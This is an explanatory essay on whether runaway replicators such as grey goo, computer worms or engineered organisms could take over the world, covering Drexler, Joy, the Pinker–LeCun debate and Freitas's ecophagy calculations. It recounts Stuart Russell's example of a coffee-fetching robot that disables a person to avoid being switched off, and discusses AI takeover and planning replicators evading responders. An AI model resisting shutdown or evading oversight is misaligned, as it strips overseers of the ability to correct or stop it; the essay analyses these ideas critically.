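# Could a runaway accident, such as grey goo or a self-replicating computer virus, take over the world?

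## The argument that people would not let a runaway accident happen

The usual reply to fears of a runaway accident is that nobody would be foolish enough to let one happen. A runaway accident is the unintended spread of a replicator beyond its makers' control. A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself from what it finds around it. Bacteria and some computer programs do this, and engineers have imagined machines that would too, some of them too small to see. Since the 1980s, scientists, novelists and computer engineers have argued over how bad such an accident could get, and some have feared that it could overrun the planet. That would not necessarily be a takeover, which means lasting control over what happens in the world. A replicator could do enormous damage without gaining that control.

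People fear a runaway accident because repeated doubling quickly produces huge numbers. If one object copies itself, then both copy themselves, and so on, there are 1,024 objects after ten doublings, a little over a million after twenty, and about a billion after thirty. With a doubling time of one day, reaching a billion takes a month. If the objects double every twenty minutes, as some bacteria do in a rich broth, it takes ten hours.

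Most of the growth also comes late. Five doublings before the count reaches a billion, there are only about 34 million objects, or about 3% of the final number. People who hadn't noticed them by then would have five doublings left to act, which for the bacteria is an hour and forty minutes.

This calculation puts no limit on growth, but in practice something always stops it. The engineer Eric Drexler illustrated both points in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which brought the idea of molecular machines to a wide public. He imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals didn't run out long before then. So the worry about a runaway accident is partly about how much of the world a replicator could use to copy itself.

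### Molecules, programs and organisms

The replicators that people worry about are molecular, digital or living.

Molecular self-replicating machines do not exist. Drexler's book described an assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds objects by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler that could build another assembler, and could find its energy and materials outdoors, would have a very large supply of both to multiply on. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario gave rise to the term "grey goo", meaning hypothetical self-replicating nanomachines that turn living matter into copies of themselves. The name has less to do with colour or texture than with Drexler's point that a replicator able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass, since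 outcompeting other life does not make it valuable. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, uses the term "global ecophagy", roughly the eating of the world's ecosystems, in preference to "grey goo".

Grey goo took up only two paragraphs and a note in Drexler's book, but the magazine *Omni* brought it to a mass readership the same year, and science-fiction writers then used it in their stories. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Michael Crichton based his novel *Prey* (2002) on it, with swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve and infect people. Drexler came to regret the idea's spread and called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

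Digital replicators are real and common. A computer virus is code that spreads by attaching itself to other programs or files, while a worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network and needs no host file. "Virus" is also used loosely for any malicious self-copying software. A worm uses the memory, processing time and connections of other people's computers.

Only living replicators have already covered the planet. They include disease germs, weeds, and animals that people have carried to continents where nothing eats them. Genetic engineering could add organisms that are new to every ecosystem. The most discussed are mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

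Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, did the most to join these fears into one. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a cover story for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share an amplifying factor that earlier weapons lacked. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put both accidents and abuses within reach of small groups. Joy feared abuse, meaning harm that someone intends when building or releasing a technology, at least as much as accident. But he stated explicitly that with grey goo, the end could come from "a simple laboratory accident".

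Joy worried far more about physical replicators than about those on computer networks, where he had spent much of his career. He thought out-of-control copying on a network could at worst disable a machine or bring down the network. For years he had set nanotechnology aside because physicists had persuaded him that it might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a colleague told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and he then thought a breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". More than 20 years later, assemblers are still hypothetical.

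Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper column that appeared six months after the essay, already called it controversial. Part of what made it so was Joy's low opinion of his own profession. After a working life spent trying to make software reliable, he concluded that engineers tend to overestimate their design abilities. His historical example was the first atomic test, in 1945. The physicist Edward Teller had calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the danger of destroying the world at three in a million, and the physicists went ahead. (Teller later dismissed the possibility entirely.)

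Joy's essay reprints a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which considers the objection that humanity would "never be foolish enough" to hand all power to machines. Kaczynski answers that no handover is necessary, because people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the crimes murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but still saw some merit in the reasoning.

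### Pinker, LeCun and the charge of stupidity

The best-known modern version of this argument comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in the 2018 Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker was responding to stories in which people give a powerful AI a goal and it pursues that goal disastrously, for instance by turning all available matter, including human bodies, into paper clips. He called these stories self-refuting. They require designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe without testing" it, and a machine that is brilliant enough to rearrange matter at will but can't understand what its makers meant. Pinker allowed that one can always imagine a malevolent, tamper-proof Doomsday Computer that is always on, and advised people not to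 build one.

Pinker's argument rests on his view of AI as an ordinary technology, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he repeats the argument (the designers are now "so idiotic") and uses norms and institutions to explain why societies handle technology this way. He argues that a society in which information flows freely can notice what a technology is doing and adapt its rules, and that prophets of doom go wrong by leaving those mechanisms out.

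Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and then chief AI scientist at Facebook, used nearly the same words but reached them through a different argument. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in September 2019, argued that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected with a small mathematical example. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance that a person will switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables that person first. The best plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button, even though nobody has programmed the robot to feel hatred or ambition.

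LeCun replied with several reasons not to worry, which The Next Web (2019) reported. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he wrote, it has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave out any way of correcting the objective later. He also argued that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, that its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would defeat it. He added that Russell's worry belonged to a fantasy world where people are smart enough to design super-intelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" about what they tell them to do.

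LeCun had been making this point for years. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes an earlier post in which he wrote that robots could take over the world only through "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", together with a complete disregard for safety. He likened this to building a car with a thousand-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. In a later interview with TIME, he compared switching on an untested superintelligence to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and filling it with a thousand passengers for its maiden flight.

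Both men still hold the position, although LeCun has found something to worry about. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he complained that the whole field is now building agents, AI systems that take actions in the world, and that almost none of them can predict what their actions will do, which he said "might be dangerous". This is a much smaller worry than takeover, but it concerns what capable engineers are doing now. Pinker has conceded less. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one about paper clips. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker returned to the dispute in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

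Pinker and LeCun are both talking about AI in these sentences, and other people apply their reasoning to nanomachines and germs. This is a natural step, since Pinker plainly regards the fears as related. His Popular Science article opens by grouping the AI stories with nanobots that engulf us and teenagers who brew a genocidal virus or take down the internet from their bedrooms.

But only the part of Pinker's argument about the designers applies to runaway accidents. Anyone able to build a self-copying nanomachine that can survive in the wild can presumably see why it might be dangerous. The part about the machine does not apply, because Pinker's AI has to be a genius that makes an elementary blunder, whereas goo, a computer worm or a bacterium has no instructions to misunderstand and needs no intelligence to spread. LeCun drew on a similar point in 2019 to reassure people that clever machines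 would be vulnerable, noting that a virus is infinitely less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.

### Four premises

The reply, applied to replicators in general, consists of four claims. Neither Pinker nor LeCun lists them, but their writing contains something close to each.

1. **The origin premise.** A replicator able to overrun the world would not arise by chance; someone would have to design it. LeCun said in the 2019 exchange that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such".
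2. **The care premise.** People able to design such a thing would see the danger and refrain, or build in limits. This is the heart of the matter for Pinker, and it is where LeCun's brakes and test flights belong.
3. **The response premise.** If one escaped, people would notice and stop it in time. LeCun's machine for hunting rogue machines is one version. Pinker's is the astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, who disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver.
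4. **The control premise.** Even an unstopped replicator would do damage without gaining control of the world. Pinker held that an AI without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam on why: a machine that designs a better chip must still get someone to manufacture it, in factories that draw on materials from all over the world.

Each of the four premises describes a barrier, and a runaway replicator would have to get past all of them to take over the world. A single barrier would therefore be enough if it were certain to hold. For example, if people always noticed an escape and stopped it, it would hardly matter how careless the designers had been.

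Even if the origin premise is certain, it rules out only accidents in which a dangerous replicator arises unplanned. Somebody might design one on purpose and then lose control of it, and the argument has to rely on the care premise to rule that out. The control premise would show only that a runaway replicator would not take over the world. The replicator could still harm people in its path.

Nobody can show that any of the four is certain, so the argument has to draw its strength from their number. This is the force of LeCun's word "conjunction". Suppose that each barrier fails one time in ten, which would be a poor record for a safety device, and suppose that the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. The chance that all four fail together is then

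1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

If four barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in 10,000. If the failures are not independent, the calculation has to use the chance that each barrier fails given that the earlier ones have failed, which can be far higher than one in ten. If two of the barriers always fail together because of a shared cause, there are in effect only three barriers, and the chance that all of them fail is one in 1,000. If three always fail together, the chance is one in 100. If all four do, it is one in ten, the same as with a single barrier.

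Even a rare shared cause can make it much more likely that all four barriers fail together. Suppose each barrier fails one time in ten overall. If the failures are independent, the chance of total failure is one in 10,000. If a single event defeats all four barriers one time in a hundred, and they otherwise fail independently, that chance rises to about one in 99. If the shared event happens only one time in a thousand, the chance is still about one in 900. An inspector who tested the barriers one at a time would not detect the shared cause, because each barrier would still fail one time in ten.

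Several things could be such a cause. A team that works in secret has fewer critics to point out the danger, and outsiders will be slower to recognise what has escaped. A designer who wrongly believes that a replicator cannot survive outdoors will not build in limits or look for it there. Someone who wants the replicator to spread makes both the origin and care premises fail, and may well work against the response too, although the result is then no longer an accident. A replicator that could plan might evade the people trying to stop it and then use the same ability to gain control.

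People also disagree about how small the remaining risk has to be. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, tried to mediate between LeCun and Russell in 2019 and suspected that this was part of what divided them. He suggested that LeCun's side might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept an existential risk at those odds.

If "one time in ten" means one project or one escape in ten, the risk builds up with every new project or escape. If the chance of total failure is one in 10,000 on each occasion, the chance of at least one total failure in a thousand occasions is nearly 10%. If it is one in 99, the chance over a hundred occasions is about 64%. The care and response premises plausibly work this way, since they depend on what particular people do on particular days. The origin premise is different, at least for nanomachines. If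 a wild, self-copying nanomachine cannot come about by chance, the risk of that kind of accident does not build up, however many occasions there are.

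## Whether self-replicating nanomachines could arise by accident

In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers to copy themselves as a normal part of making things. A single assembler placing a million carbon atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. But if it first built another assembler, and both went on copying, 42 doublings would produce enough assemblers to build the gram in a little over three hours. Anyone who wanted to make anything large would therefore start by growing a population of replicators.

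He also expected these replicators to live on common substances. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the survey by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints a passage in which Drexler explains that assemblers "will not replicate by themselves", because they need materials, energy and instructions. Ordinary chemicals, he adds, can supply the materials and the energy. So an industry based on assemblers would keep huge numbers of replicators indoors, and Drexler feared what might happen if some got out. People already had trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies, he wrote, and "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." (The better-known line about a simple laboratory accident is Joy's, although Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, credited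 it to Drexler.)

How dangerous a leak would be depends on whether a machine that copies itself in a vat could also do so in a field.

### Living outdoors

A machine in a field would have to find its own energy and raw materials. Rock would be a nearly useless source of either, according to Freitas. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock releases hundreds of billions of times less power than the nanomachine designs of the time required, and only about 0.03% of the Earth's crust is carbon. Living things are about 23% carbon and contain plenty of chemical energy, so a replicator with a diamond-like body would do best to treat them as what Freitas called "a valuable ore".

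Biological matter would be hard for a self-replicating machine to use as raw material. Wood, fat, bone and protein consist of very different molecules, and the machine would have to break each of them down into usable pieces. Even the fastest-growing bacteria digest only certain kinds of biological matter, and only within a narrow range of temperature and acidity. Some elements would also be scarce. The designs that Freitas examined contained between 4% and 8% sulphur, whereas the human body contains about 0.2%, so a replicator might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself while it gathered enough.

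Impurities would also be a problem. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a simple assembler would need raw materials that are very pure by present standards. A machine that could cope with impurities would need a more complex intake that sorts molecules in several stages. The machine would have to build every part of that intake each time it copied itself, and each part would add another chance of error.

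The machine would also need a way to reach more raw material, even if it only drifted on the wind, and it would have to carry a full set of instructions and something to read them with. Freitas estimated that a basic self-sufficient assembler, with two arms and a simple computer, might contain at least 70 million atoms, making it about as heavy as the smallest cells that can live independently. He doubted that a machine able to consume every kind of living matter could be much simpler.

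Freitas concluded that self-replicating nanomachines are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He thought they would appear only after a long, purposeful effort or from deliberate experiments in creating artificial life. This is an engineer's judgement about machines that nobody has built, but it has a sound basis. A replicator can spread only if the same machine can find fuel, digest it and copy all of its own parts. One that can digest wood but can't copy its digestive machinery, for example, will not spread.

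### Factories in place of free replicators

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that anyone would need free-living replicators to make things. That June, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, explained why in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*.

The reason for wanting self-replication was to increase manufacturing capacity quickly, but capacity can double repeatedly without any machine being able to survive alone. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one such method, exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number until the surfaces are full. The arms can't make their own parts, which come from the same kind of process that makes computer chips. They also need an outside power supply and a computer that controls every movement, so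 an arm that fell off the surface would stop working. Freitas and Merkle call the system "inherently safe".

The nanofactory that Phoenix and Drexler had in mind is a fixed machine that makes products with molecular precision. Drexler had described a desktop version the year before. Its smallest devices join molecules into small parts, and conveyors carry those parts to larger devices, which assemble them into bigger parts. This repeats until the product is big enough to pick up.

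Phoenix and Drexler argued that this would be simpler than a swarm of free replicators, because the devices in a factory can share what they need. A free replicator has to contain its own computer, power supply, chemical intake and protective shell, and build new ones for every copy. In a factory, one computer can direct many arms. Each device can also specialise in a single operation, while a free replicator must be able to make all of its own parts. This also makes the factory more efficient, because more of its machinery is making the product at any moment. Drexler summarised the argument in Times Higher Education that month, writing that systems that do not replicate themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing.

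A nanofactory would have almost none of the abilities that a wild replicator needs. It couldn't move about or use natural resources, and it wouldn't mutate in small steps as organisms do. It would run on prepared chemicals and take its instructions from outside. It could build a second nanofactory if someone supplied the chemicals and the design, and in that sense it could copy itself. But it would not be a replicator that lives on what it finds around it. For this reason Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether a machine could run away. (Drexler co-founded the institute to prepare people for nanotechnology.)

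To turn a nanofactory into grey goo, engineers would have to add the means to move, forage, digest and store instructions, and then shrink the result to the size of a cell. None of that would make the factory better at its job. Phoenix and Drexler therefore saw little incentive to do the work, and concluded that runaway replication could come only from a deliberate and difficult engineering project. But Drexler said in 2004 that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, though the tools of the time could not build one. The paper called for a ban on building anything that resembled one.

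This is the best argument for the origin premise, and it is strong for machines meant to make things indoors. Nobody has built either kind of machine, so the claim that one would be simpler than the other is based on comparing designs. But it is hard to dispute which design is simpler. Industrial machines generally do not carry their own refineries, because it is cheaper to build one refinery and deliver the fuel.

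### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley thought such an argument was unnecessary because nobody could build an assembler of this kind. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cages of carbon atoms. His Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) addressed how soon Drexler's nanobots would arrive, and the answer given under its headline was "never".

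Smalley had two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. To steer a chemical reaction, he argued, an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms near the point where a bond forms. The fingers are themselves made of atoms, so too few of them would fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a fingertip might not come off when it needs to be released. An interviewee in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* had already used both phrases in 1997 to describe the two obstacles to a universal assembler.

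Drexler replied in an open letter, published with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

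Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. A nanobot that used them would have to contain water, would have many of the weaknesses of living things, and couldn't build anything that is unstable in water. In his view, that ruled out steel, silicon and most other materials of modern technology. A dry nanobot would depend on a kind of chemistry that, he wrote, "has eluded us for centuries," and he asked Drexler to explain what that chemistry was.

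Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring together only the molecules that were supposed to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. In a flask, by contrast, molecules meet at random, and chemists rely on differences in reactivity to get the product they want. He said that the analysis in his book *Nanosystems* had withstood ten years of scrutiny. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

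Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger, since Smalley was criticizing a device that appears in none of Drexler's designs. Their disagreement about the list of reactions is real, and only experiments could settle it. In 2003, Drexler had calculations and simulations but no working machine.

Drexler's defence, though, gives little support to the fear of grey goo that he had started. He was defending a factory that, he told Smalley, would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots." His case for reliable chemistry also depended on keeping stray molecules away from the reaction, and a machine consuming leaf litter would constantly take them in. Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, an explainer from a nanotechnology trade site, similarly says that finding and sorting the right atoms is far harder in messy natural surroundings than in a controlled reactor.

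When Smalley said "never", he meant a dry self-copying machine that could build things life can't. Nature is already full of tiny wet ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this point in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. They write that algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double in number in less than a day, and that their ribosomes will build almost any protein the cell's instructions specify.

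While the two men were arguing, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop for a study that the British government had commissioned. Many of the participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The final report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), was more cautious. It found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future and advised regulators to deal with more pressing concerns. That forecast has held up, but it leaves open whether such machines are physically possible.

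### Why evolution hasn't made grey goo

Bacteria have been competing for carbon and energy for more than three billion years. If a microscopic machine could eat the whole biosphere, it seems some microbe should have evolved the ability to do so by now.

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, developed this idea in *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World in August 2004. He started with how strangely matter behaves at very small scales. Around an object the size of a bacterium or smaller, water acts like an extremely thick liquid. Molecules constantly bombard the object, making its parts bend and shake, and surfaces attract each other so strongly that a miniature submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Engineers who shrink familiar machines have to overcome these effects, but cells use them to assemble their components. Random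 jostling brings the components together, and the same surface forces that would jam a tiny gearbox make them stick in the right arrangement.

Jones argued that life already works very well at the nanoscale, and that grey goo would have to work better. Its makers would need to "out-engineer evolution" with a wholly synthetic organism better suited to the Earth than existing life is. He thought this was unrealistic for the next 20 years, and probably for much longer, because biologists had the parts list for a cell but understood little about how the parts work together. Nobody had built such an organism by 2024, when the 20 years ended.

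Supporters of molecular machines answered part of this. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that engineers have known about friction and sticking since 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry, and that Drexler analysed how to design such bearings in the 1980s. Jones didn't think that rigid nanomachines broke any physical law, but he considered them the least promising route to advanced nanotechnology because they are poorly suited to the physics at that scale.

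A deeper objection is that evolution can't reach every design that would work. Drexler argued this in a later paper, which Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* summarises. Evolution proceeds by small, uncoordinated changes, and an organism has to keep working and keep up with its competitors after each one. Suppose a machine would run better with larger gears. If only one gear grows, the machine jams. An engineer can change all the gears at once, but a lineage of organisms would have to pass through the jammed stage, where it would die out.

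Something similar could be true of living cells. Viruses depend on their hosts reading genes in the standard way. An alga whose whole genome used a different code might be immune to every existing virus, and so could perhaps outgrow its relatives. Evolution is very unlikely to produce such an alga, because it would have to change thousands of genes at once, but genetic engineers can work towards one on purpose.

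Jones admitted that he couldn't rule this out. He wrote that judging how close life is to perfect would require knowing how many times life began and what other forms lost out, possibly through bad luck. He would still be "very surprised if we can do better." The absence of natural grey goo is therefore good evidence that ordinary cells can't easily give rise to anything like it, but much weaker evidence about what a determined designer could make.

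### What could still produce one unintentionally

Drexler's point about gears is reassuring, because if small changes usually break a machine, a copying error will usually produce a broken machine rather than one that can survive outdoors. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends that engineers design machines so that small changes reliably stop them from working.

Copying alone does not make things evolve, as Yudkowsky explains in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Companies compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies, but the new ones may not resemble the old ones closely enough for improvements to build up. He bases this on an equation by the geneticist George Price. In its simplest form, for copies that on average resemble their parents, it reads

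change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is the trait, for example how well a machine tolerates dirt, w is the number of working copies a machine makes, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which measures how far machines with more of the trait also make more copies. If all the machines are identical, z doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and nothing evolves. Designers can keep the covariance close to zero by copying the instructions digitally and adding a check that stops a machine from running if its instructions have changed.

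But a rigid body does not guarantee this. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* notes that evolution acts on the genome, not the body. A machine's ability to evolve depends on whether a small change in its instructions tends to produce another working design. A blueprint lists every part, so changing one entry alters one part and probably ruins the fit. A small change to a recipe for growing the machine might instead produce a larger machine that still works. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore suggests blueprints as the safer choice. The danger from mutation depends on how carefully somebody designs the machine.

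Engineers could also use evolution as a design tool, by making many variants, keeping the ones that do best on some test, varying those and repeating. This method can find designs that nobody would have thought of, and because it reaches them through small steps that each work, they may go on evolving. Freitas was referring to this method when he wrote about experiments in artificial life, and he suggested that genetic algorithms, which do the same in software, might play a part. A researcher could run such an experiment deliberately without intending the result.

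In 2004, Kevin Bullis, a graduate student at MIT who was writing about Angela Belcher, asked Jones whether her approach could lead to molecular machines that compete in the wild. Belcher had bred short protein fragments that grip semiconductors and then engineered viruses to carry them, so that the viruses coated themselves with semiconductor and became parts of transistors. Jones answered in *Exploiting evolution for nanotechnology* that it depends on what the engineers select for. The fittest virus in Belcher's laboratory was the one that stuck best to a semiconductor, and that ability doesn't help anything compete with bacteria.

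Bullis then asked what would happen if someone set out to build nanomachines that could survive outdoors. He suggested that the military might one day want sensors that survive and multiply in the environment. Jones replied that saying grey goo would not happen by accident was an important step forward. But he could not rule out that someone would make it on purpose, and mentioned careless generals and mad scientists.

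The careless general is the more relevant of the two to a runaway accident, because the general doesn't want to destroy anything. Sensors that multiply would be useful because nobody would have to manufacture and deliver millions of them. The same goes for a machine that eats spilled oil or one that spreads solar panels across a desert. Phoenix and Drexler's comparison doesn't apply to these jobs, because a desktop nanofactory would need someone to distribute what it makes. The designers would have a reason to deliberately add every ability that a wild replicator needs. The only accident might be that the machine kept going after the job was finished, or ate something they hadn't considered.

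Even if self-replicating nanomachines couldn't arise by accident, one deliberately built to eat oil might still run out of control. Whether it did would depend on the limits its designers built in and on whether it could compete with bacteria that have been eating oil for far longer.

### Molecular machines in 2026

Engineers are still far from having that choice. Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and the artificial systems that do copy themselves need a lot of help.

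One of the simplest self-replicators is a piece of RNA, the chemical relative of DNA. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Edoardo Gianni, Philipp Holliger and colleagues, 2026) describes a strand only 45 units long that can build RNA. The researchers discovered it by searching pools of random sequences, which makes it about as close to an accidental replicator as anyone has come in a laboratory. RNA copies itself through a mirror-like partner strand, and the molecule can make both the partner and, in a separate reaction, a new copy of itself. But it works in ice, on building blocks that the researchers supply, and the yield of each reaction was about 0.2% after 72 days, so it could not sustain itself in nature, let alone consume living things.

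Larger replicators have come from living material. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues put small clusters of frog cells in a dish with loose stem cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed the loose cells into heaps, and the larger heaps developed into new swimming clusters that could repeat the process. Without redesign, the clusters produced at most two generations. The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better shapes in simulation, and a C-shaped cluster raised the maximum to four. The researchers selected directly for copying, which is what Bullis had worried about, but the clusters still died out once the supply of fresh cells ended.

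The frog cells could already move, stick together and burn fuel before anyone arranged them into clusters. A whole living organism gives a person an even greater head start, since it can also feed and reproduce. Jones had told Bullis that he found nanobots much less frightening than the real possibility that people would alter existing life, for example by making a germ more virulent.

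## How fast grey goo could spread before it was noticed

According to the response premise, if somebody built a nanomachine that could live outdoors and lost control of it, people would notice the escape and stop it in time. Freitas wrote his paper on global ecophagy in the spring of 2000, soon after Joy's essay appeared, to work out how much time they would have. Robert Bradbury, who commented on drafts and prepared the web version, recalled in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000) that Freitas had urged the Foresight Institute not to respond to Joy until there were some numbers to discuss.

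Freitas first estimated that grey goo could spread in about two hours, but he concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every kind he examined early enough for an effective defence.

### Growth with nothing to slow it

Freitas started with a single replicator weighing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, the mass of his 70-million-atom assembler. He took 100 seconds as roughly the shortest time in which it could copy itself. If every new part starts work as soon as it is ready, the total mass grows continuously:

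M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ), so t = τ ln(M/M₀).

Here M₀ is the starting mass, M is the mass at time t, and τ is the replication time. Freitas estimated that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. About 23% of that is carbon, enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of diamond-like machines. This is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, a ratio with a natural logarithm of 76. The goo would therefore use up the biosphere's carbon in 76 × 100 = 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it began work, the mass would double every 100 seconds, and the 109 doublings would take three hours.

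Scarce elements would slow the spread, but even the 41-fold delay from the shortage of sulphur would lengthen it from two hours to only about three and a half days.

Distance is a bigger obstacle. If the goo starts from N evenly spaced sites and spreads at speed v, the time it needs to cover the Earth is at least

t = (1/v) × √(4πR²/N),

where R is the Earth's radius. Machines this small could fly no faster than about 10 metres a second, which is also the average speed of the wind. From one site they would need about 26 days, which Freitas rounded to 30. From a million sites, about 20 km apart, they would need only 40 minutes.

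### The heat limit

Building things quickly also produces heat. Drexler had estimated that making diamond-like material by straightforward methods would give off about 100 million joules per kilogram. A kilogram of goo that builds another kilogram every 100 seconds would therefore give off a million watts. One gram of it, spread over a square metre of ground, would give off a thousand watts, about as much as bright midday sunshine delivers. A square metre of land carries around 10 kg of living matter, so the goo would be giving off this much heat when it had only one ten-thousandth of the mass of its food. Four more doublings, which would take only minutes, would make the ground hot enough to set wood alight.

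Freitas applied the same idea to the whole planet. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. Its temperature settles where the heat going out equals the heat coming in:

P_goo + P_sun = 4πR²εσT⁴.

P_goo is the heat that the goo gives off each second, and P_sun is the heat from sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. T is the temperature in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273. The number ε measures how well the surface radiates (Freitas used 0.97), and σ is a physical constant. With the numbers filled in, the right-hand side is 2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴. Suppose the goo's last replication cycle, in which it doubles for the final time, releases an amount of energy E. The shortest time it can take without pushing the temperature above T is then

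t_last = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

The denominator is the extra heat that the Earth can shed each second, about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts at 300 K (27°C). Freitas's value for E is 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 MJ for each of the biosphere's 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so the last cycle takes about 10⁷ seconds. In this simple model, an Earth without goo is at 281 K. If the goo warms it by only 4°C, the planet can shed about 10¹⁶ extra watts, and the last cycle takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months. The 20 months in Freitas's summary comes from this case. His other results show that the time depends strongly on temperature and on the efficiency of the chemistry.

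| Average temperature of the Earth | Last cycle at 100 MJ/kg | Last cycle at 10 MJ/kg | Last cycle at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (about 4°C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The goo would reach this heat limit early. If the Earth is allowed to warm to 300 K, goo that replicates every 100 seconds would reach the limit at about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of the biosphere. That would take less than two hours if distance were no obstacle. Consuming the rest of the biosphere would require some 17 more doublings, which Freitas calculated would take about seven months.

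### Checking the 20 months

Freitas's figure of 20 months for the goo to finish matches the length of the last doubling alone. By his reasoning, the whole heat-limited phase should take about twice as long, or more than three years. Once the goo can release only a fixed amount of heat per second, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the total is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times the length of the last doubling.

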